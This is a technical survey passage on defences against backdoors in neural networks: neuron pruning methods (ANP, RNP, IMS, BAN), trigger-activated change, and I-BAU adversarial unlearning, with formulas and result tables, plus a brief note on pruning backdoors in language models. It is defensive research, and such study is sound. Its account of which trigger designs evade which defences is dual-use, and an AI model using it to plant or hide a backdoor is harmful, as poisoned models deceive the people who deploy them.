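The repair by Lin and colleagues also addresses hybrid neurons, which serve both the backdoor and the normal task. They select the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, pool all their weights, set the 70% that changed most to zero, and leave the rest at their original values. To test whether this protects clean accuracy, they compared it with zeroing whole neurons, continuing each method until the ASR was at most 0.05%. Zeroing whole neurons left clean accuracy at 69.5% on BadNets and 76.1% on Blend, while zeroing only the most-changed weights left it at 80.9% and 82.7%.

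An accuracy near 80% is still too low, so they fine-tune the network on the clean set. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy back above 90% but also revived some of the backdoor. The ASR rose from zero to 6.39% on Blend and 7.6% on SSBA. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones, so they add a penalty on the size of the gradient:

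*L*(θ) + λ‖∇*L*(θ)‖₂.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. They approximate it by taking two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one after a small step uphill, and updating with

(1 − α)∇*L*(θ) + α∇*L*(θ + *r*∇*L*(θ)/‖∇*L*(θ)‖₂),

where *r* = 0.05 is the length of the step and α = λ/*r* = 0.7. This favours weights around which the loss changes slowly. With the penalty, the final ASR was 2.61% on Blend and 1.66% on SSBA, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

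Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method, using 2,500 clean images, left a mean ASR of 2.18%, compared with 36.53% for ANP and 29.28% for RNP. The full method's clean accuracy was 91.70%. Lin and colleagues gave RNP only 250 images because it defended poorly with 2,500. The results were less one-sided on a VGG-19 network, where ANP left a lower ASR on Blend than the weight-change method (4.77% against 6.68%) but tended to reduce clean accuracy more.

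### Using neuron noise to detect and to fine-tune

BAN, by Xu and colleagues, uses ANP's worst-case changes to weights and biases but prunes nothing. Its first purpose is to detect backdoors. The defender searches for the neuron noise that most raises the loss on clean images, then checks whether the noisy network assigns those images to a single class.

Noise can also make a clean network favour some class, so BAN adds a mask over the features that the network passes to its final classifier. The defender fits the mask so that the features it keeps classify clean images correctly and the features it leaves out classify them badly. A penalty on the mask's size stops it from keeping every feature. The defender then runs the noisy network on only the features left out. If the network has a backdoor, its predictions should concentrate on the target label.

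BAN repairs the network by fine-tuning all the weights to keep both the ordinary loss on clean images and the loss on the same images under neuron noise low. ANP's objective has the same two parts, but ANP adjusts only masks. Because BAN can change individual weights within a hybrid neuron, it can preserve the neuron's useful function. The drawback is that BAN adjusts millions of weights using a small clean set, which ANP avoids.

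Both uses depend on the noise activating the backdoor. This is a weakness because the drift toward the target label was unreliable in the earlier tests.

### A mask and its inverse

ANP and RNP test which neurons the network can lose. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the neurons marked for removal can still carry the backdoor after the defender removes the neurons needed for clean images. The method is called invertible masking using selection (IMS).

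Each neuron has two learned numbers between 0 and 1, a preliminary mask *a* and a selection value *s*. With σ now standing for the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a steepness *k* = 20, these give a mask and its inverse:

mask = σ(*k*(*a* − 0.5)) + *s* σ(*k*(0.5 − *a*)),

inverse = σ(*k*(0.5 − *a*)) + *s* σ(*k*(*a* − 0.5)).

When *s* is 1, the mask and its inverse both equal 1, and both versions of the network keep the neuron. When *s* is 0, only one version keeps it. For example, *a* = 0.9 then gives a mask of nearly 1 and an inverse of nearly 0, which marks the neuron as important for clean images. With *a* = 0.1, the values swap, and the repair prunes the neuron as part of the backdoor. Most neurons stay in a backbone shared by both versions. Without it, the mask and its inverse would have to divide the network into two separate working networks.

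The defender first fits the masks so that the masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inverse-masked network disagrees. Two problems then alternate. Write *p* for the original network's class probabilities, *p*ₘ for those of the masked network and *p*ᵥ for those of the inverse-masked one. Agreement and disagreement between two sets of probabilities *q* and *r* have the losses

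A(*q*, *r*) = −log(*q*·*r*) and D(*q*, *r*) = −log(1 − *q*·*r*).

The inner problem finds a separate perturbation δ for each clean image *x*:

min over δ of D(*p*(*x* + δ), *p*(*x*)) + A(*p*(*x* + δ), *p*ᵥ(*x* + δ)).

The perturbation has to change the original network's answer, and the inverse-masked network has to give the same new answer. Since that network lacks the neurons most important for clean images, the search tends to find perturbations that work through the backdoor. The outer problem holds δ fixed and updates the masks:

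min over *a*, *s* of A(*p*ₘ(*x*), *p*(*x*)) + A(*p*ₘ(*x* + δ), *p*(*x*)) + D(*p*ᵥ(*x* + δ), *p*(*x*)) + A(*p*(*x* + δ), *p*ᵥ(*x* + δ)) + D(*p*ᵥ(*x*), *p*(*x*)) + λ mean(*s*).

The first two terms make the repaired network give the original clean answer with or without the perturbation. The next three keep the inverse-masked network bad at the clean task and responsive to the perturbation. Dunnett and colleagues say the last term is meant to prevent excessive pruning, but as printed it favors a low *s*, which would make more neurons eligible for pruning. When they raised λ from 10 to 100 on BadNets, the ASR rose from 0 to 13.5% and the accuracy loss shrank. These changes suggest less pruning, so the printed sign may be wrong.

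They checked whether the inverse mask steers the search toward the backdoor by measuring the share of perturbed images that the network assigned to the target label. This share was above chance in most cases, and the higher it was, the lower the ASR after repair. A defender cannot run this check without knowing the target label.

The main experiment covered 288 combinations of attack, architecture, data set and poisoning rate. It compared IMS with ANP and two methods that fine-tune the weights, FT-SAM and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU). FT-SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes, and SAU trains the network against adversarial examples. The table gives medians in per cent. Recovery gap is the shortfall in correct labels on triggered images. Both it and accuracy loss are relative to the original clean accuracy. Lower is better in every row.

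| Clean images per class | Measure | ANP | IMS | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ASR | 51.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Accuracy loss | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 | Recovery gap | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 10 | ASR | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Accuracy loss | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | Recovery gap | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| 100 | ASR | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
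| 100 | Accuracy loss | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Recovery gap | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 37.1 |

IMS left a far lower ASR than ANP at every size of clean set, but it also reduced accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues call its extra accuracy loss over other pruning methods marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 17.3% for IMS and zero for ANP. Its advantage over fine-tuning is that it better restores the correct labels of triggered images when clean data are scarce. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better than IMS on all three measures.

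Some individual results were much worse than the medians. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, a MobileNet with a BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 90.1% after repair with ten images per class and 63.0% with 100. On the traffic-sign data, raising λ from 10 to 15 increased the ASR of the input-aware attack from 1.1% to 52.1%.

### What each method assumes

Researchers compare how well these methods find backdoor neurons by using trigger-activated change (TAC), the difference in a neuron's output when the true trigger is added to an input. Lin and colleagues found that weight change matched the TAC ranking better than ANP's or RNP's masks did. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in the layer just before the classifier. They found RNP the steadiest of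 the existing methods, with high overlap on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but low overlap on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

They also ran the repairs as baselines for their own method, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. The table gives the remaining ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in parentheses. Trojan stamps a small picture on the image, and LIRA uses a trigger that the attacker trained to be imperceptible.

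| Attack | ANP | RNP | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.67 (87.89) | 6.90 (93.17) | 91.38 (29.22) |
| Trojan | 100.00 (88.98) | 99.93 (93.97) | 3.57 (90.12) |
| Blend | 91.12 (89.72) | 89.07 (93.43) | 3.66 (88.76) |
| WaNet | 1.48 (92.73) | 87.78 (93.40) | 83.56 (88.14) |
| Input-aware | 0.83 (89.13) | 1.27 (93.57) | 8.37 (90.21) |
| LIRA | 99.93 (90.82) | 90.98 (93.82) | 93.77 (92.10) |

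These failures are not equally strong evidence against the ideas behind the methods. RNP barely reduced clean accuracy in any row, which suggests that it pruned very little. Iwahana and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.7 for every attack on CIFAR-10, whereas a defender following the two-point rule would have kept pruning. RNP may have ranked the neurons well but stopped too early, which would also fit its high overlap with TAC. Iwahana and colleagues ran the weight-change method with ordinary fine-tuning because they found that the penalised version lowered accuracy too much. ANP's result on Blend is stronger evidence against its approach, since it lost 3.6 points of accuracy and still left the backdoor almost intact.

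With those reservations, the methods' assumptions and the cases that count most against them are as follows.

| Method | Assumption about backdoor neurons | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Small relative changes to them do unusual damage on clean images | Feature collision, where backdoor and clean features coincide; Blend and LIRA in the later test |
| RNP | They keep working while the network unlearns the clean task, and are mostly separate from clean neurons | BadNets with few poisoned images, where pruning destroys clean accuracy |
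| Weight change | Their weights move furthest during clean unlearning | WaNet and LIRA, though without the intended fine-tuning |
| BAN | Neuron noise activates them without a trigger | No specific attack in these tests; the drift is unclear with very few clean images |
| IMS | They can still produce the backdoor without the neurons most important for clean images | Input-aware triggers on a vision transformer, where the ASR stayed above 67% |

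## Whether a backdoor sits in a few neurons

Every repair that prunes neurons relies on the claim that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor and that removing them leaves clean accuracy intact. Both parts of the claim matter. In a CIFAR-10 network whose target label is "plane", a defender could bring the ASR to zero by deleting only the output neuron for "plane", but the network would then misclassify every real plane, lowering clean accuracy by about ten points.

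A neuron can also respond strongly to the trigger without being necessary for the backdoor. It may detect the checkerboard but have no effect on later neurons, so removing it changes nothing. Or two neurons may each be enough to push the prediction to the target label, so removing either one leaves the ASR at 100%. Measuring responses can suggest which neurons to remove, but testing whether the backdoor depends on them requires removing them.

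### Measuring the response to the trigger

To measure trigger-activated change (TAC), Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, use this formula for neuron *k* of layer *l*:

TACₗₖ = (1/*N*) Σₓ ‖*f*ₗₖ(*x*) − *f*ₗₖ(*G*(*x*))‖₂.

The sum runs over *N* clean images *x*, *G*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger added, and *f*ₗₖ is the neuron's output. In a convolutional network, that output is a grid of numbers, one per position, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. If the trigger changes a four-position output from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 4), the image contributes √(9 + 16) = 5. The reverse change also contributes 5, so TAC does not show whether the trigger excites or silences a neuron. It also does not measure what later layers do with the output.

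A defender cannot compute TAC because the formula contains *G*(*x*), which requires the true trigger. Anyone who had that trigger could simply fine-tune the network on triggered images with their correct labels. A defender could use a reconstructed trigger instead, but the result would measure how neurons respond to the reconstruction.

Xu and colleagues plotted the TAC of 512 neurons, about a tenth of a ResNet-18, for networks with common backdoors and for one with no backdoor. The backdoored networks had much higher values, and some of their neurons stood out clearly from the rest. They then zeroed the weights of every neuron whose TAC was above a chosen threshold. For each of the ten attacks they tried, some threshold gave a low ASR and high clean accuracy.

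This experiment tests the effect of removing neurons as well as their response to the trigger, and it is the best evidence for localisation across different attacks. It doesn't show how few neurons are enough, because the experimenters varied a TAC threshold rather than the number of neurons removed. They also needed the trigger both to rank the neurons and to see which threshold worked.

The same experiments show that a pruning defence can fail on a localised backdoor. Fine-pruning left seven of the twelve backdoors that Xu and colleagues studied with an ASR above 70%. TAC pruning removed ten of the twelve, so it must have removed at least five of those seven. Those networks had a separable set of backdoor neurons, but low activity on clean images was a poor guide to which neurons they were.

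Fine-tuning gives some evidence that does not depend on the trigger. Xu and colleagues compared the weights of a BadNets network before and after FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that can change every weight. A few neurons changed far more than the others. But FT-SAM tends to correct neurons with unusually large weights, so part of this concentration comes from the method.

### How many neurons pruning has to remove

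The number of neurons a defender must prune depends heavily on the layer. Wu and Wang planted a backdoor triggered by a small square in two networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an output layer, and the other had only fully connected layers. Wu and Wang then applied ANP to the whole network or to selected layers.

| Where ANP pruned | Neurons pruned | Remaining ASR (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
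|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all layers | 8 of 560 | 0.32 | 99.34 → 99.22 |
| Its convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 0.43 | 99.34 → 99.04 |
| Its fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 4.42 | 99.34 → 92.48 |
| Fully connected network, all layers | 560 of 2,000 | 1.93 | 98.08 → 93.86 |

Pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer was enough to disable the backdoor. In the fully connected layer of the same network, ANP pruned 29% of the neurons, which lowered accuracy by almost seven points and left a higher ASR. Wu and Wang suspect that the neurons most related to a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers.

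Another possible explanation is the network's structure. The fully connected layer receives only what has passed through the convolutional layers, so if two channels carry the trigger's signal, cutting them keeps the signal from reaching any of the layer's 512 neurons. A convolutional neuron also detects the same pattern at every position in the image, which makes it a larger unit than a fully connected neuron. Under either explanation, a backdoor can occupy a few neurons in one layer and many in the next.

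These counts are of the neurons ANP removed, which may be more than necessary. When it could prune anywhere in the convolutional network, it removed eight neurons although two were enough. Many of the 150 neurons it removed from the fully connected layer may likewise have had little to do with the backdoor.

In ResNet-18, ANP needed to prune about 5% of the neurons, or roughly 240 of 4,810. The choice of neurons must have mattered, and general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for the fall in ASR. In tests on the Blend backdoor at the standard budget, the ten-step search pruned more neurons than the one-step search (296 instead of 233) but left a much higher ASR.

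Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found an even smaller share of neurons in language models. Their method searches for trigger words, identifies the neurons tied to them and prunes 0.1% of the model's neurons. Across six open models, this lowered the ASR to less than 5% of its original value and kept an average of 97% of performance on ordinary benchmarks.

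### Neurons that also serve the normal task

Localisation fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the normal task. *Temporal Poisoning* seems to show this for a clean-label attack on spiking networks. The networks read recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness, and the trigger alters the timing of the recorded changes without adding or removing any. Pruning the least active neurons of one layer left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the six networks.

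*Temporal Poisoning* attributes the sharing to the attacker never modifying the weights directly. That is not a sufficient explanation, because a BadNets attacker who only poisons data doesn't modify them directly either, and pruning often removes BadNets.

The order of training may be a better explanation. The experimenters trained each spiking network on clean recordings first and added the poisoned ones later, when the network already had features it could attach the trigger to. They did not compare this with training on poisoned data from the start, so this explanation remains untested.

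The pruning test was also narrow, because a small group of highly active neurons carrying the backdoor would have survived it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that backdoor neurons have low activity, but weaker evidence about how many there are.

The same experiments also tested Spectral Signatures, which finds the direction along which the neurons' combined outputs vary most and scores each training example by its position along that direction. In the convolutional network trained on moving digits, it detected essentially all the poisoned recordings at a threshold that flagged 1% of the clean ones, although pruning the same layer had not reduced the ASR at all. This suggests that the poisoned recordings left a simple trace in the layer that a defender could not find by looking for quiet neurons. Spectral Signatures did not work consistently in the other networks.

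Attackers can also deliberately spread a backdoor over many neurons. When Xu and colleagues pruned such a network by TAC, clean accuracy fell even though they had the true trigger.

### The backdoor as a direction

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) instead describe the backdoor as a direction in the network's internal values. They argue that the trigger drives the affected neurons far above zero, where a ReLU passes its input unchanged. A series of layers in that state acts as a linear map plus a constant. In a network with an ASR near 100%, a flat boundary *Wx* = *b* can then capture the triggered inputs.

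To measure this, they picked the neurons most active on triggered images, added random noise to this sub-network's inputs and fitted a linear regression to the resulting changes in each layer. The linearity score is the *R*² of the fit, which is 1 when the outputs change in exact proportion to the inputs. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.99 for BadNets, 1.00 for Blend, 0.82 for WaNet and 0.77 for SIG, compared with 0.47 for a clean network.

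The direction of a perfectly linear backdoor can involve a few neurons or hundreds. Suppose the trigger adds 20 to the target label's score, and the attack succeeds whenever the addition is more than 8. If two neurons supply 10 each, pruning those two stops the attack. If 500 neurons supply 0.04 each, pruning 25 of them only lowers the addition to 19, and the defender has to prune 300 to stop the attack.

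If the localisation claim is right, the ASR will collapse after the defender prunes a few well-chosen neurons, while clean accuracy stays steady. If the backdoor is instead a direction spread over many neurons, the ASR should stay high until the defender has removed much of the layer, and clean accuracy will probably have dropped by then. In Wu and Wang's small convolutional network, the convolutional layers fit the first prediction, while the fully connected layer looks more like the second.

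Zhang and colleagues themselves explain the success of pruning by another property, orthogonality. They compute the average gradient of the loss on 1,024 triggered images and on 1,024 clean ones, then measure the angle between the two. To see why the angle matters, let θ* be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor. For nearby weights θ, its output on a triggered image *x* is approximately

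*f*(*x*, θ) ≈ *f*(*x*, θ*) + ∇*f*(*x*, θ*)·(θ − θ*).

If further training on clean images moves the weights only at right angles to this gradient, the last term is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. The same independence should help a defender, because removing the backdoor need not disturb the normal task. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect pruning to work best when the angle is large. To that extent, their account explains localisation and is not an alternative to it.

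Zhang and colleagues' training records support the idea that networks learn the clean task and the backdoor task separately. After ten epochs, all 13 attacks they measured had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 93%, while clean accuracy was still between 68% and 82%. They also trained a BadNets network for ten epochs on poisoned data and then for 100 on clean data alone, and its ASR was still 100%. But the two tasks cannot be exactly independent in every network, because fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images lowered the BadNets ASR to 2.60% in Wu and Wang's experiments. Zhang and colleagues also count an angle of about 70° between the two tasks' gradients as orthogonal, although gradients at that angle still have a cosine similarity of 0.34.

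The angle predicts the results of pruning only at the extremes. BadNets had an angle of 79°, and ANP left an ASR of 3.8%. The composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, had an angle of 43° and an ASR of 94.9% after ANP. But ANP reduced the ASR of a photo-filter attack at 62° to 3.5%, while the ASR of the Reflection attack, at 61°, stayed at 94.3%. When Reflection and the composite attack are excluded, larger angles went with slightly higher remaining ASRs, if anything, the opposite of the prediction.

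The linear description also has exceptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, as counterexamples to the assumption that triggered images form their own cluster inside the network. A boundary that isolates triggered images would be harder to find in networks backdoored by these attacks.

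### Attack, layer and training procedure

Localisation is most likely to hold when the attacker adds a pattern that alone produces the target label, and the defender prunes a layer that the pattern's signal must pass through. It is least likely to hold when the backdoor also has to recognise ordinary features. The clearest example is the composite attack, whose trigger consists entirely of ordinary features. Its angle of 43° is almost the same as the 42° that Zhang and colleagues measured in a clean network.

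They also showed that the training procedure matters even when the trigger stays the same. In one version of a patch attack, the patch made the network assign the target label to images of every class. In another, they trained the network to respond to the patch only on images of one chosen class. This second network has to combine the patch with the features of that class, so its backdoor is more likely to share neurons with the normal task.

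| Patch attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every class | 79° | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Only on planes | 50° | 0.95 | 7.23 |
| Only on cats | 49° | 0.99 | 50.12 |
| Only on horses | 47° | 0.98 | 9.10 |

The restricted backdoors were almost as linear as the ordinary one, but fine-pruning removed them less completely, which supports the point that a linear backdoor is not always easy to prune. The angle is again only a rough guide to how easily a backdoor can be removed, because the cat version was much harder to remove than the horse version despite its slightly larger angle. Fine-pruning was also less effective when Blend and WaNet were restricted to one class, though WaNet's ASR stayed below 9%.

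The amount of poisoned data mattered much less in these experiments. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1%, 10% or 50% of the training set with the ordinary patch, the angle stayed between 78° and 80°, and fine-pruning left the ASR below 1.5% each time. This is hard to reconcile with the RNP experiments, in which pruning reduced clean accuracy much more when the attacker had poisoned few images. RNP may have struggled because of how it finds the neurons, although it was tested with as few as 250 poisoned images, while Zhang and colleagues used at least 500.

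The trigger's visibility may matter too. Xu and colleagues found that pruning defences worked better on average against WaNet's nearly invisible warp than against BadNets' visible patch. They suspect that a network needs especially strong internal features to turn such a small change in the pixels into a new label. Those features would make the neurons behind a subtle trigger easier to find.

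## Training against the worst shared perturbation with implicit hypergradients

A defender can train a network to ignore its trigger without knowing which neurons carry the backdoor, but needs a substitute for the unknown trigger. Zeng and colleagues use a universal perturbation as the substitute in their method, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU).

### One perturbation for all images

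The objective of I-BAU is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of *H*(δ, θ), with *H*(δ, θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ; θ), *y*ᵢ).

Here θ is the network's weights, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the *n* clean images and their labels, and *L* is the classification loss. *C* limits the size of δ, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. In the main experiments *C* is 10, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Turning a 5×5 black square white in an RGB image changes 75 values by 1, so the size of the change is √75, or about 8.7, which is within the bound. The same change to a 6×6 square has a size of about 10.4, which exceeds it. Unlike ANP, I-BAU perturbs images instead of neurons and can adjust every weight.

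The attacker wants only a low loss on the target label. The defender doesn't know that label, so the inner search raises the loss on the correct labels instead. This also lets the same search cover attacks with several target labels. However, the worst perturbation may be unrelated to the backdoor, because clean networks are vulnerable to universal perturbations too. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2% with one pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. On the scale above, that pattern's size is at most 1.74, far below I-BAU's bound. I-BAU therefore depends on the trigger, or something that acts like it, being among the most damaging changes the search can find.

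Standard adversarial training, described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), finds a separate perturbation for each image, which is a harsher test than using one perturbation for all of them. Suppose pattern A raises the loss on one image to 4 and leaves a second image at 0, while pattern B does the reverse. The average loss is 4 with separate perturbations, but 2 if both images must share a pattern. The worst shared perturbation can never raise the average loss more than the worst separate ones, so training against separate perturbations also protects against shared ones. According to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), training against separate perturbations considerably lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, it gave 87.25% accuracy on ordinary images and 86.1%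 under a universal perturbation, while training against a shared perturbation gave 93.5% and 91.8%.

Shafahi and colleagues posed the same minimax problem three years before I-BAU, but they used it to train robust networks from scratch on full training sets. Zeng and colleagues applied it to a backdoored network using a small set of clean data, and changed how the outer step computes its gradient.

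They also treat defences that reconstruct a trigger and then unlearn it, such as Neural Cleanse, as a special case. Those defences solve the inner problem, then hold the reconstructed trigger fixed while they solve the outer one. This ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. The match is only approximate, however, because these defences usually look for a trigger that leads to one particular label and assume that the attacker targets only a few labels.

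### Why alternating updates were unstable

An obvious way for the defender to solve the minimax problem is to alternate between searching for the worst δ with the weights fixed and taking a gradient step on the weights with δ fixed. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a BadNets backdoor, using an older algorithm to find the universal perturbation. The ASR fell overall, but slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs.

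They first blame the perturbation algorithm. It finds a perturbation for one image at a time and adds these together, so one image's contribution can cancel another's. Shafahi and colleagues note that the algorithm's outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

The second problem is that the alternating method treats δ as a constant when it updates the weights, even though changing the weights also changes the worst δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ* is the only maximiser of *H* and the loss is smooth in the weights. The gradient of the maximum is then ∂*H*/∂θ evaluated at δ*.

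In a deep network, the loss can have many peaks as δ varies, and gradient ascent may stop on a low one or partway up. It then hasn't found the maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can make the outer step misleading, and notes that practitioners usually stop the inner search early anyway. Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem holds only for convex losses, which is stricter than necessary because the formula for the derivative doesn't require convexity. They are still right that the inner search can miss the maximum.

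Even training against an exact maximiser may fail to lower the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* includes a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers this loss, but Latorre et al. give a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. When two perturbations tie for the worst, a weight change that lowers the loss under one may raise it under the other, which raises the worst-case loss. A network with several triggers of similar strength could come close to such a tie.

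### The direct and indirect terms

I-BAU's remedy is to include δ's movement in the gradient. Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the inner search returns for weights θ, and let ψ(θ) = *H*(δ(θ), θ) be the resulting loss. By the chain rule,

dψ/dθ = ∂*H*/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂*H*/∂δ.

The first term is the direct gradient, which the alternating method also uses. The second, indirect term measures how the loss changes because the perturbation changes with the weights. This term contains the response Jacobian dδ/dθ, a matrix giving the change in each pixel value of δ for a small change in each weight.

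The implicit function theorem provides a formula for this matrix. At a stationary point of the inner problem, ∂*H*/∂δ = 0. If δ(θ) stays stationary as the weights change, the derivative of that equation with respect to θ must also be zero:

*A* (dδ/dθ) + *B* = 0, so dδ/dθ = −*A*⁻¹*B*.

*A* is the matrix of second derivatives of *H* with respect to δ, known as the Hessian, and *B* is the matrix of mixed second derivatives with respect to δ and θ. The formula requires *A* to have an inverse.

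An example with one weight and one pixel shows what the extra term does. Let *H*(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2. For any θ, the maximum is at δ = θ, where *H* = θ²/2. The true gradient of the maximum is therefore θ, which equals 1 at θ = 1.

Suppose the inner search stops early, at δ = 0.5. The direct gradient is ∂*H*/∂θ = δ = 0.5, half the true value. The gradient with respect to δ is ∂*H*/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5. Since *A* = −1 and *B* = 1, the response is −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 = 1. The indirect term is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and adding it to the direct gradient gives the true value, 1. At the exact maximum, δ = 1, the direct gradient would be 1 and the indirect term 1 × 0 = 0.

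The repair is exact here only because *H* is quadratic in δ. In general, the formula for the response holds at a stationary point, where the indirect term vanishes. I-BAU uses the formula at other points, where the indirect term matters but the formula is only approximate. Zeng and colleagues defend this by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate an inaccurate Hessian. The analogy is imperfect because those methods apply an inaccurate Hessian to a correct gradient, whereas I-BAU uses the approximation to compute part of the gradient itself.

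The toy case also shows how the norm bound can make the computed gradient wrong. Suppose the bound stops δ at 0.5. The constrained maximum is then 0.5θ − 0.125, with a true gradient of 0.5. The direct term alone now gives the correct gradient, and adding the indirect term doubles it. The formula assumes that δ is free to respond to the weights, but here the bound holds δ in place. This is one reason to prefer a loose bound.

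### How the algorithm runs

One round of I-BAU has five steps.

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take *T* steps of gradient ascent on δ to raise *H*, with the norm bound limiting its size.
3. Compute both gradients, ∂*H*/∂θ and *g* = ∂*H*/∂δ, at the δ reached.
4. Approximate the indirect term with an iterative solver.
5. Add the direct and indirect terms, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

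The solver is necessary because the matrices are large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the small VGG network in the experiments has roughly 300,000 weights, so the response Jacobian would contain nearly a billion numbers. But the update needs only the product of its transpose with *g*, which has one number per weight. The solver obtains this product without building the Jacobian or inverting *A*. In the fixed-point version, it starts with a vector *v* = 0 and repeats

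*v* ← *v* + α*Av* + *g*,

where α is a step size. When *v* stops changing, −α*Av* = *g*, so the indirect term is α*B*ᵀ*v*. Automatic differentiation, the standard technique for computing gradients in deep learning software, can calculate *Av* and *B*ᵀ*v* without ever writing out *A* or *B*.

In the toy case with α = 0.5, each repetition halves *v* and adds 0.5. The values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and 0.969, approaching 1. After five repetitions, the number Zeng and colleagues use, the indirect term is 0.484, close to its exact value of 0.5.

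This works because *H* curves downwards in δ. If *A* were +1, the same procedure would give 0.5, 1.25, 2.375 and so on, growing without limit. In a deep network, *H* can curve downwards in some directions and upwards in others. Stopping after five repetitions limits the growth, but the result then no longer approximates the equation's solution.

The implicit method also saves memory because it stores only the last step of the inner search. Differentiating through every step usually means storing the whole sequence, as Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*.

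The user still has to choose a learning rate and a number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues give 0.1 as their general learning rate but used 0.0001 for a WaNet network. An example in *I-BAU*, the code published by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, uses a rate of 0.001 and three rounds.

### The convergence and generalisation theorems

The first theorem bounds the error in the hypergradient after *t* steps:

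error ≤ (*c*₁ + *c*₂(1 − *q*ᵗ)/(1 − *q*)) ρ(*t*) + *c*₃*q*ᵗ.

Here ρ(*t*) measures how far the inner search is from its stationary point, relative to the size of the solution, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ don't depend on *t*. The factor *q* is less than 1 and determines how quickly errors shrink. With the best step size, it equals (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the strongest curvature of *H* in δ to the weakest. Both parts of the bound go to zero as *t* grows. The result adapts a bound by Grazzi and colleagues.

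Five repetitions can be too few even when the assumptions hold. If κ is 10, *q* is about 0.82 and five repetitions reduce *q*ᵗ to 0.37. If κ is 100, *q* is 0.98 and *q*ᵗ is still 0.90.

The theorem's main assumption is that *H* has a single stationary point in δ and curves the same way in every direction. As printed, the theorem requires *H* to be strongly convex in δ, but gradient ascent settles at a stationary point only if *H* is strongly concave, so the sign appears to be a mistake. The loss of a deep network is generally neither. The theorem also assumes that second derivatives vary smoothly, which isn't true of the test network because the output of its max-pooling layers switches abruptly from one input to another. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that each step uses nearly the right gradient, not that the repair removes the backdoor.

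The other two theorems concern generalisation, meaning whether robustness on the clean set carries over to new images. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance of misclassifying a new image with a trigger is at most

*R* + 2*C*θ(χ + *C*)/√*n* + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2*n*)).

*R* is the share of clean-set images that the classifier gets wrong, or right only by a small margin, when the perturbation is added. *C*θ bounds the size of the weights, and χ bounds the size of an image. Sharing one δ helps because the bound for separate perturbations has an extra factor of √*d* in the middle term, where *d* is the number of pixel values (√*d* is about 55 for CIFAR-10).

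The bound gives little information at realistic sizes. With 5,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.05. If the weight bound is 1 and the data include a nearly white image, whose norm is about 55, the middle term is about 1.8. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound then rules nothing out. With 100 images, the last term rises to 0.37, yet I-BAU still worked with that few in one experiment.

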